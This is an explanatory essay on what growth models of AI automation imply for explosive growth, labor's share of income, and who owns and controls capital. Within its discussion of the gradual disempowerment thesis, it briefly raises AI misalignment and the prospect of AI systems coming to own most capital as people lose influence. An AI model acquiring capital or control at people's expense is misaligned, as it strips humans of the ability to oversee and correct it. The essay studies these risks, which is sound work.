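# What explosive-growth models of AI imply about who receives output and who controls it

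## Output, income, ownership and control

Growth models are small systems of equations that relate an economy's output to its workers, machines and technology. Economists have used them to study what might happen if artificial intelligence (AI) could do the work that people now do. In many of these models, output then grows very fast, workers' share of income falls towards zero, or both. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same prospect but addresses a different question, arguing that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them.

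The hypothetical economy considered here grows 30% a year and employs nobody. Machines run its farms, factories and laboratories, and they build more machines. Thirty percent is a common threshold for "explosive growth". Davidson (2021) applied it to the yearly growth of gross world product in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* In a companion post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), he compared it with the world economy's growth since 1900, which has been about 3% a year. Output doubles every 20 to 30 years at that rate, but would double every two or three years at 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, kept the threshold but measured each year's output against the highest of any earlier year, so that a rebound after a disaster does not count. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive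 growth this century at about even, but cautioned against much confidence in that estimate.

Output growth, the division of income between labor and capital, the ownership of capital and the control of its use are four separate matters in this economy. The description specifies how fast output grows. It also implies that all income goes to the owners of capital, because nobody works for wages. But it doesn't specify who the owners are. They could be eight billion people with equal holdings, a few dozen families, a government or the AI systems themselves. The owners could direct the machines or only receive payments from them.

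### Production and factor shares

A production function gives the output an economy can make from its inputs. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) explains the simplest version, Y = F(K, L), for non-economists. Y is output, L is labor (the work people do) and K is capital, meaning everything productive besides labor, from a barber's scissors to a data center. In a competitive market, each input earns its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it, because a rival firm would outbid any firm that paid less. If doubling both inputs doubles output, these payments add up to total output. The labor share is the fraction of income that people receive for work, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital.

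Suppose ten workers and twenty machines make 100 units of output a year. Each worker earns 6 and each machine earns 2 for its owner. Wages total 60 and capital income totals 40, so the labor share is 60% and the capital share is 40%.

These numbers are close to the American ones. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the US labor share has stayed around 60% for over a century. It has fallen recently, though. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites official statistics showing a drop from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, and the economist Loukas Karabarbounis found that by 2022 the share was at its lowest since the Great Depression.

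The effect of adding machines on income shares depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which firms raise their use of machines relative to workers when the relative price of machines falls by 1%. Suppose the twenty machines become forty while the ten workers stay ten, and the elasticity is constant. If it is 0.5, output rises from 100 to 125, but income per machine falls to about 0.78, so total machine income falls from 40 to 31 and the capital share drops to 25%. If the elasticity is 2, output rises to about 136, machine income rises to 66, and the capital share climbs to 49%. If it is 1, the shares stay the same. Total wages rise in every case (to 94 with an elasticity of 0.5 and to 70 with an elasticity of 2), so pay can rise even when the labor share falls.

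*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) compares an elasticity below 1 to owning all the oases in a desert. If the owners dig until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell but earn less from it in total. Most economists think roughly this relationship holds between capital and labor today, but Trammell and Patel expect AI to end it.

Under full automation, machines can do every task that production needs, though people may still work. Trammell and Patel's definition requires that every good and service, or a close substitute, be feasible to automate and that capital be abundant. The amount of capital relative to labor greatly affects both output and labor's share of income, as Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) illustrates. Fully automating an economy with equal amounts of capital and labor doubles output and leaves labor with half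 of income. With ten times as much capital as labor, output grows elevenfold and labor's share is one eleventh. An economy in which nobody works is at the far end of this range.

### What growth models are for

Modern growth theory developed around two regularities that the economist Nicholas Kaldor described in the 1950s: output per person in industrial countries grows at a roughly constant rate, and labor's share of income stays roughly constant. To explain them, a model needs the economy's total capital stock, its total labor supply, the fraction of income that people save and the state of technology. In the standard Solow model, as Acemoglu (2024) presents it in *Economic Growth Lectures 2-3*, households save a fixed fraction of their income and a single production function represents all firms. Output and the labor share therefore don't depend on which households own the machines.

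Most work on AI and growth keeps this focus. In the later version of their review (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek ask when AI would cause the growth rate to stop being constant, and what would then happen to factor shares and wages. They find that under almost any standard assumptions, machines that substitute closely for labor in production lead to much faster growth and a labor share that falls towards zero.

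Leaving out owners and governments is a reasonable way to study growth, but it becomes a problem when someone reads the result as a forecast of society. Jan Kulveit, the lead author of the disempowerment paper, makes this point in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026). He says economic modeling reduces the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few differential equations, and the hard part is choosing what to keep. He accepts narrow models whose authors state their limits, but he wants economists who model a world after artificial general intelligence (AGI) to state whether AIs own capital in their models and what system of government they assume. These are questions about ownership and control, which the Solow setup has no variables for.

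### Why each answer leaves the next one open

An economy's growth rate does not determine how its income is divided. Trammell and Korinek construct a case in which machines build more machines unaided, but making consumer goods still takes both machines and people, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between them. Labor then keeps a constant share however fast consumption grows. If that share is 60%, the capital stock would have to grow about 93% a year for consumption to grow 30% a year. They set the case aside because it depends on the elasticity being exactly 1, so it shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely. The opposite has already happened on a small scale, when the US labor share fell after 1987 without a growth explosion.

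The split of income between labor and capital doesn't determine which people receive it. Economists call the division among people the personal distribution. Trammell and Patel point out that two private firms grow 60 to 80% of America's carrots, but this adds almost nothing to income inequality because carrots bring in so little of the country's income. Concentrated ownership of an asset matters for the personal distribution when the asset earns a large share of total income. If capital received all income, people's incomes before taxes would depend almost entirely on how much capital they owned. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and on present holdings they would receive no market income. But capital could also receive all income if everyone owned an equal amount of it, or if the state owned it. State ownership need not mean central planning, since Trammell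 and Patel imagine AI entrepreneurs competing with one another using state-owned capital.

Ownership is a legal claim to an asset and its income. Control is the effective power to decide how to use it. A person can have one without the other, for instance when a family trust leaves wealth to heirs without giving them the right to spend it quickly. Ownership also depends on enforcement from outside the economy. As Kulveit describes it, a property right is often a row in a database that a state or a company runs, and the right holds only as long as somebody with power enforces it.

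The computer scientist David Duvenaud, another author of the disempowerment paper, offered two historical cases in an interview. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly missed out on the wealth that industry created. Kings who once owned everything ended up as figureheads. These are analogies, and in both of them power went to other people rather than to machines. Still, they show that owning a lot at the start doesn't guarantee owning a lot later or having the power to command.

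### The human share of income

A simple piece of accounting connects the division of income to ownership. Call the fraction of all capital that belongs to people, and not to AI systems, the human share of wealth. Then:

**human share of income = labor share + (capital share × human share of wealth)**

This holds before taxes and transfers, and while only humans earn wages. It also assumes that a unit of capital earns the same return whoever owns it. If AI-owned capital earned more, the human share of income would be lower than the formula gives.

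| Labor share | Capital share | Human share of wealth | Human share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 100% | 60% + 40% = 100% |
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% + 20% = 80% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% + 100% = 100% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% + 50% = 50% |

As long as people own all the capital, they receive all the income, even if the labor share falls from 60% to zero. The fall moves income from some people to others, possibly on an enormous scale. It also makes human income depend more on ownership. With a labor share of 60%, losing ownership of half the capital costs humanity a fifth of its income, and losing all of it would still leave people with 60%. If the labor share is zero, the same losses would take half of human income and all of it, respectively.

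Human income can grow even while the human share of total income falls. Output that grows 30% a year is almost 14 times larger after ten years. If the human share of income fell from 100% to 50% over that decade, human income would still be nearly seven times what it was. It would shrink only if the human share fell by more than about 23% each year.

The published equation closest to this formula is in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026). It adds up a country's wages, income from physical capital and income from AI services, then subtracts the capital and AI income that goes to foreigners or to autonomous AI. The paper notes that it makes no difference to the country's people which of the two receives the money. Merging AI services into capital, dropping taxes and dividing by total income turns this equation into the one above.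 Unlike the formula here, the paper treats AI income as lost to humans once an autonomous AI administers the proceeds, and it allows that a company's managers might grant the AI that authority voluntarily. Human shareholders could still hold full legal title in that case. The formula here counts only title, so it would show a human share of 100% even if people no longer made any decisions.

### The gradual disempowerment thesis

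Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well largely because they depended on human labor and thought. As AI takes over that work, competition gradually pushes people out, without any coordinated seizure of power, until their loss of influence is effectively irreversible. In the milder version, relative disempowerment, people stay rich while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs.

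One objection to the gradual disempowerment thesis is that growth theorists had already derived a labor share near zero, and the thesis merely restates their result in the language of power. Davidson raises a related but different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people will stop earning wages and that very few of them may end up with economic power. But he does not see why humans as a whole should lose out, because by default all income would then flow to the owners of capital, who are human. He finds the thesis useful for understanding two other dangers, the concentration of power and AI misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims other than those of the people they are meant to serve), but does not consider gradual disempowerment an important risk in its own right.

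In terms of the formula, Davidson expects the labor share to go to zero and the human share of wealth to stay near 100%, at least if AI is well aligned. Kulveit expects both to fall. He wrote in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay that AIs will probably end up owning the capital, leaving humans with a share of roughly zero, and that human control of the state depends on much besides economics. A model in which every owner is human can't be used to decide between these views, because it assumes that the human share of wealth is 100%.

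## What full automation does to growth and to labor's share

Davidson and Kulveit disagree about who will own the machines, but both expect the labor share to go to zero. Economists usually derive that result from a task model, which treats production as a list of tasks that machines gradually take over from people. The same kind of model can also produce explosive growth, but the two results rest on different assumptions, and either can hold without the other.

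### The race between automation and accumulation

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treats AI as the latest stage of the automation that began with the spinning jenny and the steam engine. In the model, only people can do a task until it is automated, after which one machine can do what one person did. Output combines all the tasks, with an elasticity of substitution σ between them.

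Let β be the fraction of tasks that machines do, and suppose the economy spreads its machines evenly over those tasks and its workers evenly over the rest. Leaving out general improvements in technology for now, output is:

**Y = [β^(1/σ) × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−β)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))**

Capital's share of income is what one more machine would add to output, times the number of machines, divided by output. That works out to:

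**capital share = β^(1/σ) × (K/Y)^((σ−1)/σ)**

Aghion and his co-authors set σ below 1, which means that doing one task very well doesn't make up for doing another badly. In the formula for the capital share, β then has a positive exponent and K/Y a negative one. Automating more tasks raises the capital share, but adding more machines lowers it, because the things machines make get cheaper faster than people buy more of them. Spending shifts to whatever still needs human work, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

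With σ at 0.5, the ratio of the capital share to the labor share is (β/(1−β))² divided by the number of machines per worker. Here is an economy that first automates and then accumulates:

| | Tasks that machines do | Machines per worker | Output per worker | Capital share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 4.5 | 4.2 | 33% | 2.8 |
| After a wave of automation | 75% | 4.5 | 5.3 | 67% | 1.8 |
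| After machines quadruple | 75% | 18 | 10.7 | 33% | 7.1 |

The wave of automation doubles the capital share and cuts the wage by more than a third, even though output rises. Quadrupling the machines then restores the original shares and raises the wage to two and a half times its original level.

With σ below 1, capital ends up with nearly all income only if automation is fast enough relative to capital accumulation. When few human tasks remain, they must disappear faster than (1−σ) times the growth rate of machines per worker. If σ is 0.5 and machines per worker grow 4% a year, machines have to take over more than 2% of the remaining human tasks each year for the capital share to keep rising.

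Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The automated fraction approaches 100%, yet the capital share levels off at about a third and output grows steadily. People do only a tiny fraction of the tasks, but those tasks are essential and expensive. If automation is fast enough relative to investment, the capital share instead approaches 100%, a result they credit to the economist Pascual Restrepo.

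They take the pace of automation as given, and say that economists don't yet know enough to do better. This is a gap because capital accumulation encourages automation. More machines per worker raise wages, and high wages give firms a reason to automate. Nottingham makes this point in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* against the hope that there will always be enough complex work for people.

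Mookherjee and Ray (2020) model this mechanism in *Growth, Automation and the Long Run Share of Labor*. They assume that people can save up to own more machines but can't multiply their own labor in the same way. In every industry, robots can replace people if wages are high enough relative to the price of robots. As capital accumulates, wages rise and robots become cheaper than people in one industry after another, so the labor share goes to zero even without technical progress. This requires the robot industry to eventually automate itself, so that the price of robots follows the price of other machines rather than the wages of the engineers who build them. The result also fails if people increasingly want human-made things as they get richer, or if new technology systematically favors human work.

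### When machines can do every task

If β is 1, the labor term drops out of the production function and leaves Y = K. Putting general technology back in gives Y = AK, where A is what one machine produces in a year. People can still work, so output is actually A(K + L), but with enough machines the workers make almost no difference to the total.

Under full automation, the growth rate depends on how much output goes into making more machines. If each unit of capital yields A units of output a year, owners save a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of machines wears out each year, the capital stock and output both grow at sA − δ. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* has a version in which a unit of capital yields half a unit of output a year, households save 56% of income in the long run and 10% of capital wears out each year. Growth is then 28% minus 10%, or 18% a year. This capital-driven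 growth needs no new workers or ideas because reinvested capital income sustains it.

Full automation removes workers as a limit on growth, but growth need not be explosive, or even fast, because it still depends on the saving rate, how quickly machines wear out and how much they produce. If households in the same economy saved only 20% of output, new machines would just replace the worn-out ones and growth would be zero. At the 56% saving rate, each unit of capital would have to yield about 0.71 units of output a year for growth to reach the 30% threshold.

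The growth rate also stays constant unless A rises. Suppose A rises by 2% a year, as it might if human scientists carried on as before. Growth in the 18% economy then starts at 20% a year and reaches 48% after 35 years, when A has doubled. Aghion and his co-authors call this a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date.

Automated research can produce more extreme growth. Suppose machines generate all new ideas, and the yearly addition to the stock of ideas A is K × A^φ, where K is the stock of machines and φ captures how much existing ideas help with finding new ones. More ideas raise output, more output pays for more machines, and more machines generate more ideas. If K grows in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^φ, so it rises as ideas accumulate.

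If φ is 0.5, every doubling raises the growth rate by 41%, so the next doubling takes only 71% as long. If the first takes ten years, the next three take about seven, five and three and a half. Infinitely many doublings fit into about 34 years, so the equation gives infinite output by then. Aghion and his co-authors call this a Type II explosion. It is best read as growth speeding up until it meets some limit that the equation leaves out, such as energy or raw materials.

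In this version, people still make all the goods, and growth explodes only if φ is above zero. Korinek and Suh show that if machines also do enough of the goods production, growth explodes even when ideas get much harder to find as the stock of ideas grows.

### A constant wage and a vanishing share

In the simplest case of full automation, Y = A(K + L), the wage and labor's share depend on different variables. One more worker adds A to output, so the wage is A however many machines there are. Labor's share is L/(K + L), which doesn't depend on A.

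Suppose the economy starts with as much capital as labor, and capital doubles every year while the number of workers stays the same. Labor's share of output falls from 50% to 33% after one year, 3% after five and 0.1% after ten. By then output has grown more than 500-fold, but each worker still earns what she did at the start. If technology also improved by 5% a year, her wage would be 63% higher after ten years, but labor's share would still be 0.1%.

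A falling labor share can accompany faster wage growth, and there is some evidence that it has. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, David Autor and B. N. Kausik treat the average wage as the labor share times output per hour. Automation lowers the labor share but raises output per hour. They estimate that the fall in the labor share accounted for about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and that further automation would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied. Their estimates assume competitive markets. If the share fell because firms gained market power, that would have directly reduced wages. The estimates also describe economies in which people still do many tasks, so they can't be extended to one in which people do none.

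### Explosive growth and a vanishing share are separate results

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives a labor share of zero without a growth explosion. He measures the stock of machines by compute, the total calculation the economy's computers can perform, and assumes that enough compute can replicate any kind of work. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing without more of it. His examples include producing energy, advancing science and keeping order. Other work, such as crafts and hospitality, is supplementary. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too, and some supplementary work may be left entirely to people.

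A worker in this economy earns at most the value of the compute it would take to replace her. That amount stops growing in the long run while total compute keeps growing, so labor's share of income goes to zero. Output grows at the same rate as compute. If AI also does the science, output grows somewhat faster than compute, but still at a constant rate.

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, so extra output never speeds it up and economic growth doesn't accelerate. The economy's growth rate therefore depends on that assumed rate. By his figures, the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. If compute kept growing at that pace and AI also did the science, output growth would probably exceed Davidson's 30% threshold without ever accelerating. If the economy instead spent a fixed fraction of its output on new compute, growth would accelerate,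 because better technology would raise output, which would fund more compute and so improve technology further.

Restrepo's figures also suggest that the labor share could take decades to vanish. He puts a human brain at roughly 10^15 to 10^18 calculations a second and all the world's computers at about 10^21. Eight billion brains would then have 8,000 to 8 million times the computers' capacity. If that capacity grew 29% a year, computers would need 35 to 62 years to catch up, and even then Restrepo's upper limit on the labor share would be 50%. This estimate is very rough. The compute used to train leading AI systems has grown far faster than 29% a year, and replacing a worker may take much less compute than simulating a brain.

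Growth can also explode while labor keeps a large share. Aghion and colleagues construct such a case with an elasticity of exactly 1, φ equal to one half, and machines doing half the tasks in both goods production and research. Growth explodes if doubling the stock of ideas raises output by more than about 41%. With that elasticity, the labor share in goods production equals the fraction of tasks that people do, so it stays at 50%. This case depends on an elasticity of exactly 1, as does the example in which labor keeps a constant share of fast-growing consumption. With σ below 1, Aghion and colleagues find that growth explodes only if machines do every task.

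*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) fits a task model to US data and simulates the future under three assumptions. If machines eventually do everything, the capital share goes to 100% and growth explodes. If people always keep a small set of tasks, the labor share goes to 100% and growth slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. On a path between these two, the shares stay constant. Output per person is very similar on all three paths for the next 75 years, so during that time an observer could learn very little from the growth rate about where the labor share was heading.

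In Jones and Tonetti's main simulation, growth accelerates, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and only 19% higher by 2060. The gains are small because of weak links, the slowly improving human tasks that limit total output even when rapidly improving machines do most of the others. They warn that these numbers will change, since they used ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry machines had already taken over. They also calibrate the model to past automation, so the acceleration will come sooner if AI takes over tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

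Researchers agree more on what would produce an explosion than on whether one will happen. Jones and Tonetti list Davidson's 2021 report and Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 paper among the works that trace a possible explosion to AI automating both goods production and research. The 2023 version of Trammell and Korinek's review first considers AI in the production of goods, where capital can in effect copy itself, and then in the production of knowledge. These accounts share a loop in which output buys machines and machines produce more output or more ideas, without any human input that has to grow alongside them. Restrepo's model shows no acceleration because its compute grows independently of output. Jones and Tonetti's model accelerates slowly because tasks done by humans constrain the loop for decades.

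Labor's share can vanish even without that loop. It will vanish if machines compete with people in the work that matters and then come to outnumber them, however slowly.

### Wages in Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek and Suh study the transition, which matters more to the people living through it than the long run does. They rank tasks by complexity, or roughly how much compute a machine needs to perform them. The maximum complexity that machines can handle grows exponentially. The main unknown is whether the complexity of human work also has a maximum. If it doesn't, machines will never be able to do all of it. But brains have limited computing power, so there may be a most complex task that people can do, in which case machines will eventually be able to do it too.

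In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* they simulate four cases:

| Scenario | What machines can do | Path of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, with no end to the tasks | Rise indefinitely, roughly in line with output growth of 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
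| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large fraction of tasks soon, but a long tail only slowly | Collapse early, then start to recover around year 9 |

The baseline AGI scenario inspired the one chart in *Gradual Disempowerment*, as Nottingham notes.

Wages collapse before full automation because labor stops being scarce once the tasks that still need people are too few to occupy every worker. With ten machines per worker, this happens when machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, or about 91%. Some workers then have to compete directly with machines, and because workers in the model are interchangeable, everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns. In one calculation with strongly complementary tasks, the wage bill rises until machines can do more than 80% of tasks, then falls by about 85%.

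In the simulations, labor's share of income starts at about 66%. The wage collapses from about 1.4 to 0.5, a fall of nearly two thirds. In both AGI scenarios, wages then stay at that level while output grows 18% a year, so labor's share approaches zero. In the bout-of-automation scenario, wages eventually rise, because once enough machines have accumulated for the automated tasks, labor becomes scarce again in the remaining ones.

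Restrepo is more optimistic about wages. He argues that workers as a group can't end up earning less than before AGI, because they could always set up a zone without it and produce as they used to. But he starts from an economy where labor is the only input. Korinek and Suh's workers earn high wages at the start because they have plenty of capital to work with. If they formed their own zone, they would have to rent machines at the much higher price caused by full automation. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if production also needs other scarce resources, such as land.

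The speed of automation matters even when the tasks never run out. With the same parameter values, wages keep growing as long as the remaining human tasks shrink by less than 18% a year. Below 9% a year, labor also keeps a constant share of income in the long run. Between 9% and 18%, wages grow forever and the labor share still goes to zero. (The published proposition gives a labor share of one for this range. That looks like a slip, because wages there grow more slowly than output.)

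Korinek and Suh also extend the model, beyond its four scenarios, to "nostalgic jobs" that society reserves for people, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. Law and custom could also explain the slow tail in the bout of automation scenario. They imagine a government that holds back automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the baseline AGI scenario, the government would step in around year 14, and wages would then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost everything it could have produced.

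Two other extensions have opposite effects on wages. If machines also automate research, A rises without limit and wages rise with it, even as the labor share falls. If production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, and 10% of income goes to that resource, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and fall to what a machine earns within 25 years. Growth in this case is not explosive and eventually stops.

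### A taste for human-made goods

All of this assumes that buyers don't care whether a person or a machine did the work. Restrepo defends the assumption by asking whether anyone would keep a sick child away from a far better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch. For concerts and football matches, though, human performers are part of what people pay for. Trammell shows in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that even a mild preference for human work could preserve the labor share.

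He imagines consumers whose satisfaction is 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is the amount of machine-made goods they consume and L is the amount of human-made goods. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods at most one, so people could live very well without any human-made goods.

If L stays at 1, because the number of workers is limited, and K grows, labor's share of spending rises from 9% when K is 1 to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Prices depend on what one more unit of each good is worth to consumers. Once people have enough machine-made goods, each further doubling of their quantity cuts the value of an extra unit by more than half, so total spending on them falls. Human-made goods keep their value because their supply can't grow.

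Standard growth models tend to miss this because they assume a single good, output, that people can either consume or turn into machines, so labor can limit consumption only if it also limits the building of machines. Trammell treats consumption goods and machines as separate goods. Machines could then build machines at an explosive rate with no human help, while people spent nearly all their income on one another's performances.

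Still, he expects the labor share to fall. Many things besides human work will stay scarce, including natural resources, beaches, historical artifacts and anything under patent. Mining already makes up 1.2% of US output, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6%. People and governments also want more of some goods, such as weapons and lawyers, when their rivals have more, and some buyers may never tire of others, such as extra years of life. If machines supply any of these and spending on them keeps up, labor's share can still go to zero.

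Another problem is that human services take up the customer's time. Listening to a human singer takes an evening, and the better the alternatives get, the more the listener gives up by spending the evening that way. Trammell compares human services to slow, bumpy horses, which most people wouldn't go back to riding even for free.

His most important argument is that new products draw spending away from existing ones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend all their money on songs. A thousand years later, singers still receive close to zero percent of income, because people invented other things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. Original Coca-Cola fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today, even though its maker could restrict supply. Forethought also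 cites research by the economist Joachim Hubmer on the recent fall in the US labor share, which found that richer people do spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive goods, but that new uses for capital outweighed this effect.

The analogies can't settle whether labor's share would stay well above zero. Coca-Cola competes with other drinks, while a human performer may offer something that, by definition, no machine can imitate. Trammell himself notes that people pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, which play far better. But labor's share could stay that high without helping most people if all of it went to a few star entertainers.

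### Where the labor share stands

Employee pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income. That is well below the 58.4% for 2019 that Autor and Kausik cite, but most of the gap probably comes from how statisticians measure labor's share. A self-employed plumber earns some of her income from her work and some from her tools and her firm's reputation, and nobody records the split. A measure that counts only employees leaves out all of her income, while other measures add an estimate of the part she earns by working. Measures also divide by different totals. Gross domestic income includes some taxes and the money firms need to replace worn-out equipment, but many measures leave out one or both, and some cover only private business.

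In an economy with a gross income of 100, suppose employees earn 50, the self-employed earn 6 for their work, and 15 goes to replacing worn-out equipment. Labor's share is 50% if only employees count, 56% if the self-employed are included, and 66% if the 15 is also subtracted from gross income. Comparisons over time therefore have to use the same measure throughout. If the official labor-share series in *Resolving the automation paradox* kept falling at its 1987–2019 pace, it would take about two more centuries to reach zero.

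Economists still disagree about why labor's share has fallen. Autor and Kausik list technology, globalization, the growing dominance of large firms, weaker unions and an aging population among the leading explanations. Only technology is related to automation, so a falling labor share isn't by itself a sign that full automation is near.

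## In what sense the growth models are neutral on distribution

The growth models that predict a labor share of zero don't determine who would own the machines. They are neutral on distribution in that they leave out how income is divided among people and, under strict conditions, their growth rates don't depend on who owns the wealth. But they make many assumptions about who has power, usually without stating them.

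### One household or none

Aghion and colleagues don't model households. In every version of their model, the economy invests a constant fraction of output in new machines, and the equations don't specify who consumes the rest. The fraction invested stays the same even when capital's share of income rises from a third to 100%, although the people who receive income at the end may be quite different from those who received it at the start.

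*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* models all people as one representative household that earns all the wages and owns all the capital. Korinek and Suh write that in the simplest version this household "makes no interesting economic decisions". In the version with growth, it chooses how much to save.

A household like this can gain from automation that would ruin many real households. At the start of the simulations, it owns 4.6 units of capital and supplies one unit of labor. Its income is about 2.14, of which 1.40 is wages. If machines suddenly became able to do every task, its wage would fall to 0.50, but its capital income would more than triple to 2.30, raising its total income by 31% to 2.80.

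If the household is split into many people who do the same amount of work but own different amounts of capital, someone with no capital loses 64% of her income overnight, while someone with the average amount gains 31%. Anyone with less than about 58% of the average capital loses income. Trammell and Patel report that the bottom 90% of American households own 7% of the public stocks that households hold. If people owned all capital in those proportions, at least three quarters of them would be worse off. Total output is the same however the capital is divided among them, so a model with one household gives the same results for every division.

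In one extension of their model, Korinek and Suh do let workers differ in skill and in how easily machines can replace them. A shrinking group of superstars then earns ever more, while most people's work loses much of its value. But this inequality is in pay, so it matters less for the distribution of total income as labor's share falls.

The models also do not specify who decides what the machines do. Korinek and Suh note that their economy has no market imperfections, so its outcome is "first-best", meaning that nobody could rearrange production to make the household better off. A planner who owned every machine and cared only about the household would therefore choose the same outcome as a market with millions of owners, and the equations fit both economies equally well. The outcome is "first-best" only for the household as a whole. A collapse in wages counts as harmless in the model because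 the household that loses the wages also receives the capital income.

### Why owners' shares can stay fixed

A growth model can leave out ownership without making its forecast less accurate if growth would be the same whoever owned the capital. This holds in a simple case after full automation.

Suppose each unit of capital earns its owner r a year, after the cost of replacing worn-out machines. In an AK economy r is A − δ, and it doesn't fall as machines accumulate. Leave wages out for now. If owner i has wealth kᵢ and consumes cᵢ a year, then:

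**yearly change in kᵢ = r × kᵢ − cᵢ**

Suppose also that every owner has log utility, so that 1% more consumption is worth the same to her whether she consumes a lot or a little. She discounts the future at a rate ρ, which means that satisfaction a year from now counts for about ρ less than satisfaction today. Saving earns her r and waiting costs her ρ, so her best plan is to let consumption grow at r − ρ. The only way to do this without either running out of wealth or leaving some of it unspent forever is to consume a fraction ρ of her wealth each year. Substituting that into the equation gives:

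**yearly change in kᵢ = (r − ρ) × kᵢ**

Every owner's wealth therefore grows at r − ρ, whether she has one machine or a billion. Total capital K grows at the same rate, so each owner's share of it never changes:

**kᵢ(t) / K(t) = kᵢ(0) / K(0)**

Output is A × K, so its path depends on how much capital there is at the start and not on who has it.

Log utility is convenient but not essential. In Korinek and Suh's version, consumption grows at (A − ρ − δ)/η, where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Log utility is the case where η is 1. Any other value gives the same result as long as all owners share it. Korinek and Suh set η at 2, r comes to 40% and ρ is 4%, so everyone's wealth grows 18% a year and everyone consumes 22% of it. Here is what happens to 100 units of capital under three different patterns of ownership:

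| Owners at the start | Their capital after ten years | Total capital | Yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people with 50 each | 262 each | 523 | 262 |
| One person with 90, another with 10 | 471 and 52 | 523 | 262 |
| An AI system with 90, a person with 10 | 471 and 52 | 523 | 262 |

When one owner starts with 90 units and the other with 10, the gap between them grows from 80 units to 419, even though the ratio stays at nine to one.

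The table can include the AI system as an owner because the derivation doesn't require owners to be human. An owner is defined only by an amount of capital, a rate of return and a rule for spending, so a charitable foundation or a government would also qualify. The human share of wealth on the day of full automation is an input to the model, and the share stays at that level afterwards, at 100% if people owned everything and at 10% in the last row. Kulveit expects this share to fall to roughly zero, so he has to reject at least one of the model's conditions, and he rejects several.

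### What the fixed shares depend on

Wages change the result for people who start with little. After full automation, each worker in Korinek and Suh's economy earns 0.5 a year, as much as 1.25 units of capital would earn after depreciation. If a worker can count on that wage forever, the sum of her capital and these 1.25 units grows 18% a year and stays a fixed share of the total. Someone who owned nothing on the day of full automation, when the average person owned 4.6 units, would eventually own about 21% as much as the average person.

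To get there she would have to save 45% of a wage that had just fallen by nearly two thirds. If she used to spend everything she earned, her consumption would drop from 1.40 to less than 0.28 and take about ten years to recover. Many people couldn't live through that, and anyone who spent the whole wage instead would never own anything.

She also needs someone to hire her. Economists often invoke comparative advantage here, the principle that even a partner who is worse at everything is worth trading with, because the better one's time is limited. Kulveit replies in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* that an AI system's time isn't limited in the same way, since its owner can start another copy. The principle would still hold, but so could a wage of one ten-thousandth of today's minimum. At that wage, small frictions such as people's inability to work at machine speed could make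 them unemployable. The wage in the model is best read as an upper limit, because the model assumes that employing a person costs nothing beyond her pay.

Trammell and Patel write that income inequality would stabilize after full automation if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved at the same rate and earned the same return. In the derivation above, saving rates are equal because everyone has the same ρ and η, but Trammell and Patel expect the rich to save more and earn higher returns. Even if all four conditions held, inequality could stabilize at a very high level. They suggest a Gini coefficient of 0.95, where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person receives everything. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

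Equal returns also require all capital to be alike or to have had time to adjust. In another extension, Korinek and Suh treat compute as a separate kind of capital that can only do certain tasks. Compute may earn very high returns until enough of it accumulates, which could take a long time, and then it earns the same as other capital. Until then, people who owned chips would pull ahead of people who owned trucks, even if both saved equally.

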